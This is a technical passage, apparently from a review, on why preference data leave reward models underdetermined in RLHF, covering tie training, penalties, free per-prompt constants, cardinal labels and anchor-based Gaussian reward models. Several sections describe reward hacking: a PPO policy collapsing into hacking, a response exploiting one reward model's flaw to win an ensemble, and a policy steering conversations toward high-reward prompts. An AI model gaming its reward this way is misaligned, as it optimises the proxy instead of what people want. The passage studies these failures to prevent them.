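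Now suppose that 100 of 10,000 comparisons set a short correct answer against a long wrong one. If annotators care only about correctness, the correct answer wins 90% of these as well. The score gap in the new pairs is w_correct − w_length, so the loss varies along the old line of equally good fits and has only one minimum. As the dataset grows in the same proportions, the fit converges to w_correct = 2.197 and w_length = 0 from any starting point.

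With a finite dataset, the two gaps differ greatly in precision. The standard error of a log-odds estimated from n comparisons with win rate p is 1/√(np(1 − p)). That gives about 0.03 for the sum of the weights, from 9,900 pairs, and 0.33 for their difference, from 100. Although the standard error of the difference is ten times larger, the estimate of 2.197 is still more than six standard errors from zero. Adding another million pairs of the kind that measures the sum would not reduce the standard error of the difference.

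Real features usually don't overlap completely. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers two normally distributed qualities of a response, such as truthfulness and instruction-following, with correlation ρ. The share of pairs in which each response is better on one of the two qualities is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 14% at a correlation of 0.9 and 4.5% at 0.99. With so few informative pairs, the estimated weights are more variable and more sensitive to outliers.

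When separating pairs are scarce, even a small penalty can override most of their effect. In the example they make up 1% of the data, so the curvature of the average loss along the old line is about a hundredth of the curvature across it. A ridge penalty with λ = 0.01 reduces the sum of the weights from 2.20 to 1.99, a modest loss of fit. But it reduces the difference from 2.197 to 0.32, removing most of what the model learned from the 100 pairs. To keep the difference at 1.99, λ would have to be 0.0001. A developer who tuned λ on ordinary held-out pairs might never notice the problem.

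Image classification shows a similar contrast between plentiful ordinary data and a few separating cases. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 images of three-digit numbers in which ink colour tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited single digits so that colour and shape disagreed, the networks departed from the shape-based label 26% of the time, as often as a rule that used only colour. An average of 13.6 well-chosen edits per image was enough to determine which features a network was using, provided the true explanation was among the candidates.

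Pairs of equally good answers can also decide between the fits. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, call this tie training. In the example, a tie would be a long correct answer and a short correct one, with the winner picked at random. Their scores differ only by w_length, and because the labels are evenly split, the loss is smallest when that weight is zero. Ties therefore act much like the penalty on the length weight, but nobody has to identify length as the problem first. They also push the weight on any other irrelevant feature that differs within the pairs toward zero.

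In their theory, ordinary comparisons work less well than in the example above. They prove that a model trained on such comparisons puts some weight on irrelevant features even with unlimited, correctly labelled data. The proof assumes that training changes the feature weights only a little, so that score gaps stay small, whereas in the example the weights can change until they reproduce the choice probabilities exactly.

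An accompanying post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, describes experiments that fit the pessimistic view. The researchers trained a small neural network on comparisons where irrelevant features correlated with quality, then tested it on ones where this correlation was reversed. Accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

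They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend hotels, on data where irrelevant details such as the street number had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value. Its accuracy was 92% on similar data and 64% when the correlation was reversed. Adding 30% ties with large differences in the irrelevant details raised accuracy on the reversed data to 87% and left accuracy on the similar data unchanged. Ties with only small differences raised accuracy on the reversed data to 77%, which suggests that the contrast within the pairs mattered and not just the extra data. The hotels were synthetic and the model was small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real preference data.

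### Selection can take longer than training

The selection result describes where the minimum of L + λA lies, but it does not guarantee that a training run reaches it. Only the penalty moves the weights along the flat direction, so training takes longer to reach the minimum when the penalty is weaker.

With the ridge penalty at λ = 0.001, a learning rate of 0.1, and starting weights of w_length = 2 and w_correct = 0, the sum of the weights settles within 300 steps of gradient descent. The difference between them shrinks by only 0.02% per step, so it has fallen from 2 to just 1.88 by then and takes about 3,500 steps to halve. If the developers stop at step 300, the reward model still prefers the long wrong answer by nearly as much as it did without a penalty. The loss curve would barely show the problem, since the penalised loss has less than 0.002 left to fall.

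Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that this two-stage pattern is general for small weight decay, which is the ridge penalty applied during training. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, until they reach a set of solutions where the loss is flat. At a time of order 1/λ, they begin to drift along that set towards smaller weights. Training forever and then letting λ go to 0 therefore gives the ridge solution, while letting λ go to 0 first gives the solution that the starting point selects. The theorem excludes data that a classifier can separate perfectly, because the weights then grow without limit.

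Boursier and colleagues propose that the slow drift explains grokking, in which a network fits its training data quickly but does well on new data only much later. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) also proves that, for vanishingly small learning rates and weight decay, training after a perfect fit amounts to minimising the size of the weights while keeping the fit perfect.

Experiments support the link to time. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), changing the learning rate tenfold changed the delay before generalisation sevenfold, but the norm of the weights when the model generalised stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. The delay depended on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, which also sets the speed of the drift in the reward model example.

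### Signals that nobody chose

The starting point of training can determine the solution as decisively as a penalty can. For linear models, gradient descent with very small steps ends at the best fit nearest to where it started. Whittle and colleagues explain that a vanishing penalty on the distance from the start would select the same solution. A training procedure's tendency to favour some solutions without an explicit penalty is called its implicit bias. In the example, the weights 0.10 and 2.10 are the point on the line closest to 0 and 2. Ordinary ridge gives the same answer as unpenalised training only if all the weights start at zero.

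In networks that learn their own features, the match is less exact. Whittle and colleagues prove that even a vanishingly small penalty on distance from the starting weights can move the solution to a different perfect fit from the one gradient descent alone would reach. They argue that the damage is greatest in pretrained networks, where the starting weights carry useful information. Reward models start from pretrained weights, and Eisenstein and colleagues have measured how much the random seed used in pretraining affects them. A little weight decay can therefore change which reward function is learned, even when it has no visible effect on accuracy.

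The optimiser also matters. Suppose again that the length feature equals 2 for long answers, and that both weights start at zero. Plain gradient descent moves the length weight twice as fast as the correctness weight, because the length weight's gradient is twice as large, and the long wrong answer ends up leading by 1.32. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, so the two weights move at the same rate. Both end at 0.73, and the long wrong answer leads by only 0.73.

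Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, measured effects of this kind in neural networks that forecast how much share prices will fluctuate. They trained networks with different optimisers from identical starting weights on identical batches. In eleven of twelve comparisons, predictions differed 1.3 to 7.8 times more between optimisers than between repeated runs with either optimiser alone. The predictions differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. Share prices are much noisier than most preference data, so these figures should not be expected to carry over to reward models. But the experiment shows that an optimiser can select between functions that look equally good on a test set.

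The outcome depends on how strong a deliberate signal is relative to these accidental ones. If ordinary weight decay acts on both weights and an extra penalty nine times as strong acts on length, the limit is w_correct = 2.00 and w_length = 0.20. Dividing both penalties by a thousand doesn't change this limit, but training takes a thousand times longer to reach it.

### When the loss has a slope

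A small signal can't decide the outcome when the feedback favours the wrong reward function. Suppose that half of the comparisons pair a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and that annotators, impressed by length, pick the correct answer in only 30% of them. The other half are the original pairs. The best fit is now w_correct = 0.68 and w_length = 1.52, which puts the long wrong answer ahead by 0.85. The loss rises in every direction away from this fit, so no other fit is equally good.

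A penalty on the length weight with λ = 0.001 reduces the long wrong answer's lead from 0.85 to 0.83. In the original dataset, the same penalty could turn a lead of 2.0 for the long wrong answer into a lead of 2.197 for the short correct one. λ would have to be about 0.24 for the two answers to score equally here, and the predicted win rate in the original pairs would then fall from 90% to 70%. Even an unlimited penalty, which removes length from the reward model, would give the short correct answer only a 60% chance of winning, because the correctness weight would have to average over good and bad labels.

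The two cases are ends of a scale. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that a small addition to the training data moves the solution of direct preference optimisation by the gradient of the added term multiplied by the inverse of the curvature of the original loss. The movement is small where the existing data determine the weights firmly. It grows as the curvature falls, and at zero curvature the formula breaks down and the selection result applies instead.

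Developers can check whether a signal is choosing among equally good fits or correcting something the data determine by reducing λ and training for long enough. A choice among equally good fits will stay the same, but a correction will fade in proportion to λ. Fading shows only that the comparisons determine the weight, and developers would still need another source to know whether that weight is correct.

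Extra labels are also limited by the judgment of whoever provides them. The post on tie training describes the method as a remedy for wrong generalisation, not for wrong feedback. A commenter on the post imagines judges who see only whether an answer looks good, either at a glance or after careful inspection. Ties that the careful judges approve would reduce the weight the reward model gives to whatever impresses people at a glance. But if a long wrong answer fools the careful judges too, they may declare it equal to a correct one, and training on that tie would teach the reward model to ignore the difference.

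## The free constant for each prompt and the penalty that removes it

Annotators choose between two emails to a professor or between two poems about the sea, but nobody asks them whether an email is better than a poem. Every term in the Bradley-Terry loss therefore contains two responses to the same prompt, and any number C(x) that depends only on the prompt drops out:

[r(x, y1) + C(x)] − [r(x, y2) + C(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

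The constant C(x) could be 5 for an email prompt and −40 for a poem prompt without changing the loss. A dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves at least 10,000 such constants undetermined.

### One constant for each connected group

A prompt can have more than one free constant. If each response is a point and a line joins any two that have been compared, the comparisons fix the scores up to one constant for each connected group of points. This is why *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) recommends analysing each group separately. For example, if annotators compared only A with B and C with D, all answers to the same prompt, raising the scores of A and B by 10 would leave the loss unchanged but could change which of the four scores highest.

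The problem is much smaller in sport, where statisticians use the same model. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) fits it to the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. The schedule linked all 30 teams, so only one constant was free. A preference dataset with 10,000 prompts and one pair of responses for each has 10,000 separate groups, each with its own free constant, so it lacks half of the information needed to score all 20,000 responses.

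A reward model can't set all these constants independently, because one network scores every response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the classical theory does not carry over directly for this reason. Similar prompts will probably get similar constants. But the constants depend on the architecture and the starting weights, not on the labels, so two training runs on the same data can end with different constants.

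### When the constant matters

Best-of-n sampling compares responses to one prompt, so adding the same constant to all their rewards doesn't change which one it selects. The constant also doesn't change the optimal policy under a KL penalty, because it cancels against the normalizer Z(x). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove the result for the policy in *Direct Preference Optimization* and conclude that it is enough to learn any reward function that differs from the right one only by a constant for each prompt.

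The constant can still make that policy harder to reach. Suppose a policy picks between two responses with probability 0.5 each, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the first. A basic policy-gradient method samples a response and multiplies its reward by the slope of its log-probability, which is 0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. With rewards of 1 and −1, both samples give an estimate of 0.5. If we add 10 to both rewards, the estimates become 5.5 and −4.5. They still average 0.5, but each one is now mostly noise. Developers usually reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward. The baseline can be a learned estimate of the expected reward, though some earlier work that Rafailov and colleagues mention used the score of a human-written response.

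The result about the best policy also assumes the prompt is fixed. In a conversation, the first reply influences the user's next message, which becomes part of the next prompt. If training sums a separate score for every turn, the policy can raise its total by steering the conversation towards prompts with high constants.

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) describes a similar failure for an agent that moves through a grid to a goal. The shortest path pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A longer path avoids this. A reward model that gives +1 for the goal, −1 for the irreversible push and 0 otherwise scores the unsafe path at 0 and the safe one at +1. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but the unsafe path takes five steps and the safe one seven, so their totals become −5 and −6. An agent trained on the shifted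 reward therefore pushes the box into the corner.

Any shift below −0.5 per step reverses the order, and a large positive shift would reward the agent for putting off reaching the goal. Fixing the average reward removes the ambiguity, but the comparisons don't determine which average is right. Frye and Feige note that developers would have to tune the average for every new task, and that trying wrong values could be dangerous. They instead train the policy directly on the preferences. Comparisons between whole paths would also help, since a person who consistently prefers the safe path shows that the shift is above −0.5. When a language model gets one score for a whole response, the constant is added only once, however long the response is. If a reward model scored each reasoning step and training added up the scores, the constant would be multiplied by the number of steps.

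Combining several reward models raises a different problem, because each model's free constant can change which answer wins. Suppose three models score a sound answer at 0, 1 and 1, and score an answer that exploits a flaw in the first model at 3, −2 and −1. The sound answer has the higher median (1 to −1) and the higher minimum (0 to −2). Now add 10 to both of the second model's scores and subtract 10 from both of the third's, which changes neither model's loss. The medians become 0 and 3, the same as the first model's scores, so the flawed answer wins. If we instead subtract 10 from both of the first model's scores, the minimums become −10 and −7, again the first model's scores, and the flawed answer wins.

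With constants this far apart, the median or minimum is the score from whichever model has the middle or lowest constant, so it is no longer a cautious summary of all three models. That model can also change from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues call such statistics meaningless unless the constants agree. The mean is safer because different constants shift it equally for every response to a prompt. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, another cautious rule they tried, has the same weakness as the median, since differences between the constants would outweigh differences in how the models score the answers.

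### Testing the penalty

Eisenstein and colleagues needed comparable constants for their experiments on combining reward models, which come up again in the discussion of policy optimisation. They added a penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair, so that the loss becomes

−log sigmoid(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)) + η · (r(x, y+) + r(x, y−))²,

where y+ is the preferred response, y− is the rejected one, and η is a small positive weight. (They print the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, apparently a slip, since that would reward large sums.) They used η = 0.01 for both of their preference datasets.

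On a single pair, the penalty removes the free constant without changing the margin. With η = 0.01, scores of 7 and 5 sum to 12 and incur a penalty of 0.01 × 144 = 1.44, while scores of 1 and −1 incur none, and the margin is 2 in both cases. Because the sum and the difference of two scores can vary independently, the minimum for any positive η has a sum of zero and the same margin as without the penalty.

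With three responses to a prompt, the penalty starts to affect the margins. If annotators compare all three pairs and the scores are c + 1, c and c − 1, the sums are 2c + 1, 2c and 2c − 1, and their squares add up to

12c² + 2.

Setting c to zero removes the first term, but the 2 remains, and only smaller gaps can reduce it. For n responses with every pair compared, the squared sums come to

(n − 2) · (sum of the squared scores) + (sum of the scores)².

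The first term is an ordinary ridge penalty, which vanishes only when n is 2.

A larger η shrinks the fitted gaps between scores more. Suppose the true gaps between neighbouring responses are 1, and unlimited comparisons are spread evenly over the three pairs. The fitted gaps are then 0.95 with η = 0.01 and 0.70 with η = 0.1. A penalty on the square of the three scores' sum would avoid this, because it can reach zero without changing the gaps. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* uses a penalty of this form and shows that it causes no bias when the true scores sum to zero.

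Training libraries set different defaults for the penalty, so the default weight is worth checking. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for the reward trainer in its TRL library, recommends a weight of 0.01, but the trainer leaves the penalty off unless the developer sets it. Both the recommendation and the default were unchanged in an August 2026 copy of the documentation. In June 2026, the source code of EasyDeL, another training library, had the same penalty on by default with a weight of 0.1. The difference hardly matters for datasets with one pair per prompt, but the larger weight noticeably compresses the scores when a dataset ranks several answers to each prompt.

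Hugging Face also mentions the older practice of subtracting a model's average score from each of its scores. This removes one constant for the whole dataset but leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

The zero that the penalty produces is only a convention. The penalty pulls each pair's average score to zero even if both answers to one prompt are excellent and both answers to another are terrible. This can cause wrong rankings even within a prompt. Suppose the true scores of A, B, C and D are 5, 4, −4 and −5, and annotators compared only A with B and C with D. The penalised fit is 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which ranks C above B. A network might have learned from the text that C and D are bad answers, but the penalty would still pull their average score toward zero.

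### Margins that grow without limit

Most preference datasets contain a single label for each pair. Considered alone, such a pair has no best finite margin, just like a pair on which annotators always agree. Glickman cites Ford's 1957 condition that finite estimates exist only if every group of competitors has both beaten and lost to someone outside it, which a pair with one label does not satisfy.

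The penalty on the sum doesn't limit the margin between scores, because scores of 50 and −50 satisfy it as well as scores of 1 and −1. In practice, developers stop training long before margins become enormous, and a network that has to fit conflicting labels on similar pairs can't enlarge every margin at once. But if a network is flexible enough to memorise the labels, nothing in the loss stops the margins from growing.

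Penalising the square of each score limits both the margin between scores and the constant added to them, because the sum of two squares depends on both the sum and the difference of the scores. Glickman describes two alternatives that add imaginary results to the data. The first uses pseudo-games, which credit each competitor with a small fraction of a win and of a loss against every other competitor. These limit the margins but leave the constant free, because they involve only differences between real competitors' scores. The second adds a phantom player whose score is fixed at zero and gives every real competitor a fractional win and a fractional loss against it, which limits the margins and also determines the constant.

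| Addition to the loss | Fixes the constant? | Fitted margin for a pair with one label |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Unlimited |
| Squared sum of the two scores, any weight | Yes | Unlimited |
| Square of each score, weight 0.01 | Yes | 3.4 |
| Pseudo-games, 1/98 of a win each way | No | 4.6 |
| Phantom player, 0.01 of a win and a loss for each response | Yes | 4.8 |

The finite margins in the table come from the additions, since the label records only which response won. Glickman suggests choosing the strength of pseudo-games by asking how sure one should be, after seeing A beat B once, that A would win again. An answer of 99% means adding 1/98 of a win each way, which gives a margin of 4.6, while an answer of 75% means adding half a win each way, which gives a margin of 1.1.

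### Other ways to set the level

Another option is to give one response a fixed score and measure the rest against it. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) compares this with requiring the scores to sum to zero, and finds that the zero-sum rule minimises the total variance of the estimated scores. For example, if there are two responses and the estimated margin between them has variance v, the zero-sum rule sets their scores to plus and minus half the margin. Each score then has variance v/4, for a total of v/2. Fixing one score at zero gives the other the full variance v. The margin is equally uncertain either way, but errors in a reference response's score carry over to every score measured against it.

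Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract a reference during policy training and leave the reward model as it is. Their method, Preference As Reward, generates a reference response y_ref to the same prompt and trains the policy on

sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

C(x) cancels, and the result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response beats the reference. The default method averages this estimate over ten references, though a single reference worked about as well.

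The subtraction matters because the sigmoid is curved. Suppose two responses score 6 and 7 because their prompt has a high constant. Without a reference, the sigmoid turns these scores into 0.9975 and 0.9991, so the policy gains almost nothing from the better response. If we first subtract a reference score of 6, the sigmoid gives 0.50 and 0.73. In the experiments, the sigmoid did much worse with no reference than with one.

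Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, on about 33,000 examples. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. After one pass through the data, the model trained with Preference As Reward won 70.8% of these comparisons, corrected for length. The model trained on the raw reward won 0.1%, because its policy had collapsed into reward hacking.

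The gap nearly disappears if each method stops at its best checkpoint. The raw reward then has a win rate of 70.5%, and Preference As Reward has 69.4%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't raise peak performance, and claim only that it gives developers more time to stop before the policy deteriorates.

These results don't make clear how much of the benefit comes from removing the constant, because the method also caps the reward at 1. One baseline penalised the square of each score while training the reward model, which fixes the constant and limits the margins. Its win rate was 69.4% at its best checkpoint but 0% at the end. Rescaling rewards to lie between their running minimum and maximum, without a reference response, still gave a win rate of 67.0% at the end, so limiting the reward during policy training probably helped more than centring it. Fu and colleagues also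 found no reward hacking under group relative policy optimisation, which compares each response with others to the same prompt and so removes the constant automatically. They attribute this to the algorithm having no separate network for predicting rewards. In PPO, large rewards had destabilised that network.

Direct preference optimisation chooses its constant through the formula for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that it picks, from each set of equivalent reward functions, the one for which Z(x) = 1. The reward is then

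r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

With β = 1 and two responses that were equally likely under the reference model, a margin of 2 gives scores of 0.57 and −1.43. A score of zero means training left the response's probability unchanged, which has little to do with whether the response is good. If the reference model already gave the right answer 99% of the time, that answer can never score above 0.01, because its probability can rise by only one percentage point.

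Requiring Z(x) = 1 fixes the constant only when the scores of all possible responses are taken together, and the loss contains just two of them. The constant for a disconnected group of responses therefore remains free, which leaves the group's total probability undetermined. Suppose the reference model gives two compared responses a probability of 0.4 each and a third, uncompared response 0.2. New probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 produce the same loss as 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, because the first response is three times as likely as the second in both cases. With the latter probabilities, training has made the preferred response less likely than it was and moved probability to a response that no annotator has seen.

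Labels on single responses avoid the problem. For one summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on individual examples to judge whether a source text supports a given statement. If a score is the log-odds that the source supports a summary, zero means an even chance. Adding 5 would raise that probability to about 99%, which would no longer fit the labels. The researchers could therefore combine these models without adjustment. However, the labels fix the level only for factual support, and a well-supported summary can still be poor in other ways.

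## Extra labels that fix the level, spread and strength of preferences

When an annotator picks the better of two responses, the choice doesn't show how much better it is. Developers can ignore this if they can improve the answer to each prompt separately, but it matters when improving the answer to one prompt makes the answer to another worse.

### Why rankings within prompts do not rank policies

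Ordinal data record only which response is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the preferred policy from such data, however many comparisons it receives. Their proof needs only two policies and two prompts. Policy 1 answers the first prompt better, and policy 2 answers the second better. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on which answer is better for every prompt, but Ana cares more about the first prompt and Ben about the second. Ana then prefers policy 1 and Ben prefers policy 2. Because they would label every comparison identically, an algorithm given only their labels returns the same policy for both, which is the wrong policy for one of them.

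In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another model improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is better overall by 99.6.

The result depends on which policies are available. If one of them gives the best answer to every prompt, rankings are enough to find it. Rankings are also enough for best-of-n sampling, because it chooses separately for each prompt. A KL penalty does create trade-offs between prompts, since it acts much like a fixed limit on the policy's total divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two responses to each prompt equal probability, and β is 1. A reward gap of 2 raises the better response's probability to 0.88, at a KL divergence of 0.33. A gap of 0.2 raises it only to 0.55, at a divergence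 of 0.005. If the reward model has the sizes of the gaps wrong, the policy changes most on the wrong prompts.

Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 validation comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than at the start. Some of these increases could reflect ordinary failure to generalise rather than trade-offs.

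The theorem assumes that the labels contain no noise. Skalse and colleagues showed that if people follow the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of each gap. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this works in practice, partly because most datasets have only one label per pair. A network can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs. Their other objection, that choice rates may not reflect how much a difference matters, is harder to answer. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are close to 100%, although the second difference matters far more. More labels would measure the rates more precisely but wouldn't show which difference is more important.

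### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their remedy is to collect cardinal data, which also record the size of a preference. Annotators state their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. If w is the amount for moving from response y to response y′, training minimises

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²,

averaged over the dataset. A stated value of 5 then counts for as much as five improvements worth 1 each, whatever the prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, once the data cover every prompt and response, maximising the average of this reward selects the preferred policy. They assume that the value of money rises in proportion to its amount. The free constant for each prompt remains, but it is harmless here too.

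The researchers hired five annotators, who labelled over 25,000 pairs from two public sources of chatbot conversations. The annotators reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than picking the better response. Nobody paid the stated amounts, and some labels express value relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars. Since people use money differently, the researchers divided each annotator's values by their standard deviation. This puts everyone on a common scale only if they all saw improvements of similar importance. If one annotator got the medical questions, the division would shrink their large values to match everyone else's. On a small set of shared pairs, the annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

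The most direct test used pairs of policies that differed on just three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which whole policy they preferred. The researchers then trained a mixture of the two policies on the annotators' labels for the individual prompts, and checked whether it gave more weight to the preferred policy. Cardinal DPO, which fits the amounts annotators stated, did so in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the cardinal version was right 91.7% of the time and the ordinary version 33.3%. Ties count as correct for both. Whitfill and Slocum report that they piloted several set-ups and expanded this one after promising results, so the difference may be somewhat inflated.

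In a simulation with Mistral-7B, an open language model, cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. But the cardinal labels were exact differences in the same reward that the researchers later used for scoring, so they were more precise than any human annotator's labels would be.

The same model favoured the preferred response about equally often whether it was trained on the human labels with cardinal DPO (51.6%) or ordinary DPO (51.1%). Weighting each pair by its stated value widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. Cardinal DPO did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style, with 55.6% against 66.7%, as one would expect if it gives up small improvements for large ones. These results vary a lot with β. When β was 0.01 instead of 0.1, the weighted figures were 75.6% and 47.2%, and the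 researchers give no error bars for them.

### A mean and a spread for each response

Annotators also disagree with each other. A joke that half of them love and half hate might win as many comparisons as a bland answer that nobody minds. A Bradley-Terry model gives each response only one score, so it can represent disagreement only by moving the scores closer together.

A Gaussian reward model gives each response two numbers, a mean r and a standard deviation s, referred to here as its spread. The value that people place on the response follows a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is then

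Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927.

According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, these probabilities stay the same if a constant is added to every mean, or if all the means and spreads are multiplied by the same positive number. For example, if two responses have means of 1 and 0 and spreads of 1, the better one wins 76% of the time, and the same is true with means of 10 and 0 and spreads of 10. In the Bradley-Terry model, the amount of noise is fixed, so multiplying the scores by ten would change the probabilities.

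The paper states both changes with a single constant and a single multiplier, but each prompt can have its own constant and multiplier, just as it can have its own constant in the Bradley-Terry model. A free multiplier for each prompt creates the same problem that Ana and Ben posed. A model could multiply or divide the means and spreads for the medical question by 100 and fit the comparisons equally well.

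With a single pair per prompt, the spreads are even less determined. Spreads of 1 and 1 give the same probability as spreads of 1.4 and 0.2, because the squares add up to 2 in both cases, so we can't tell from the comparisons which of the two responses people disagree about. A prompt needs at least four responses, all compared with each other, before there are as many probabilities as unknowns (six of each, after fixing the constant and the multiplier). A network has less freedom than this count suggests, because it shares what it learns across prompts.

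### Two thresholds determine both numbers

The remedy in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* is to label individual responses against two fixed thresholds, called anchors. One might ask whether a response is at least acceptable, and whether it is excellent. Let τ1 and τ2 be the thresholds, with τ1 < τ2, and let q1 and q2 be the probabilities that the response's value exceeds them. Under the Gaussian model,

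q1 = Φ((r − τ1)/s) and q2 = Φ((r − τ2)/s).

Applying the inverse of Φ to each probability gives two numbers, z1 and z2, which satisfy

r − τ1 = s·z1 and r − τ2 = s·z2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r and leaves τ2 − τ1 = s(z1 − z2). Therefore

s = (τ2 − τ1)/(z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s·z1.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and that 93.3% of people find a response acceptable while 50% find it excellent. The corresponding normal quantiles are z1 = 1.5 and z2 = 0, so the spread is s = 2/1.5 = 1.33 and the mean is r = −1 + 1.33 × 1.5 = 1. With only the lower threshold, a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1 would fit equally well, since (0.5 + 1)/1 is also 1.5. The upper threshold rules out these values because they imply that only 31% of people would find the response excellent.

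The thresholds have to be far enough apart. If we overestimate q1 by one percentage point in the example, the estimated spread falls from 1.33 to 1.27. With thresholds of 0.95 and 1.05, the same error would lower it to 1.00. Extreme thresholds are also a poor choice, since nearly every response would get the same label.

The derivation determines the mean and the spread from the anchors alone, and the proof that the combined training loss has a unique best solution also relies only on the anchor labels. Comparisons can still make the estimates more precise. However, the paper's bound on the estimation error depends on the size of the smaller dataset, so a large supply of comparisons cannot make up for a shortage of anchor labels.

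### What the anchor experiments measured

Existing preference datasets rarely contain labels on single responses, so the researchers generated them with other models. They used Skywork-Reward-V2, an openly available reward model, and two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which graded each response on six qualities. For each model, the researchers set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The anchor loss had a weight of 0.1 relative to the preference loss.

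The reward models started from three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and were trained on four datasets of 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Each comparison had several votes, and the training target was the share of votes for each response. The voters were people in three of the datasets and ten reward models in the fourth, PersonalLLM. The table gives the accuracy in percent on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs with known winners. The table's last row appears to list the accuracies of the models that supplied the anchor labels.

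| Training data and model size | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7 | 73.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.6 |
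| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 83.8 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| The labelling model itself | | | 93.1 | 86.1 | 81.7 |

The gains are large on MultiPref and small or absent on HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM. The largest gain, 22 points, is over a Bradley-Terry model that did worse than guessing. Training that model on the majority vote instead of the vote shares raised its accuracy to 58.6%, which reduces the gain to about 8 points.

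Results on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, are weaker. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy was 59.3% with Bradley-Terry and 58.2% with DeepSeek-Flash anchors. When the model was trained on HelpSteer3, the same anchors raised accuracy slightly, from 60.9% to 61.4%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* also reports that, with the smallest model, the method beat nearly all the baselines on RewardBench using only half of the anchor labels.

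The researchers used the reward models to select responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and to train it. They scored the results with a gold reward model, which is a stronger model that stands in for human judgment. In best-of-n sampling with up to 64 responses, the reward models with anchors selected better responses than all the baselines. Selecting by a low quantile of the reward, which is the mean minus a multiple of the spread, worked even better. At the 10th percentile, for example, a response with a mean of 1 and a spread of 1.33 scores −0.71, so it ranks below one with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, which scores −0.14.

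During PPO training on 20,000 prompts, the gold score held up with anchors but fell quickly with the plain Gaussian model and with Bradley-Terry on majority votes. The paper does not list Bradley-Terry on vote shares among the models that deteriorated quickly, so a reward model may not need an identified spread to avoid the collapse.

### Identification or borrowed knowledge

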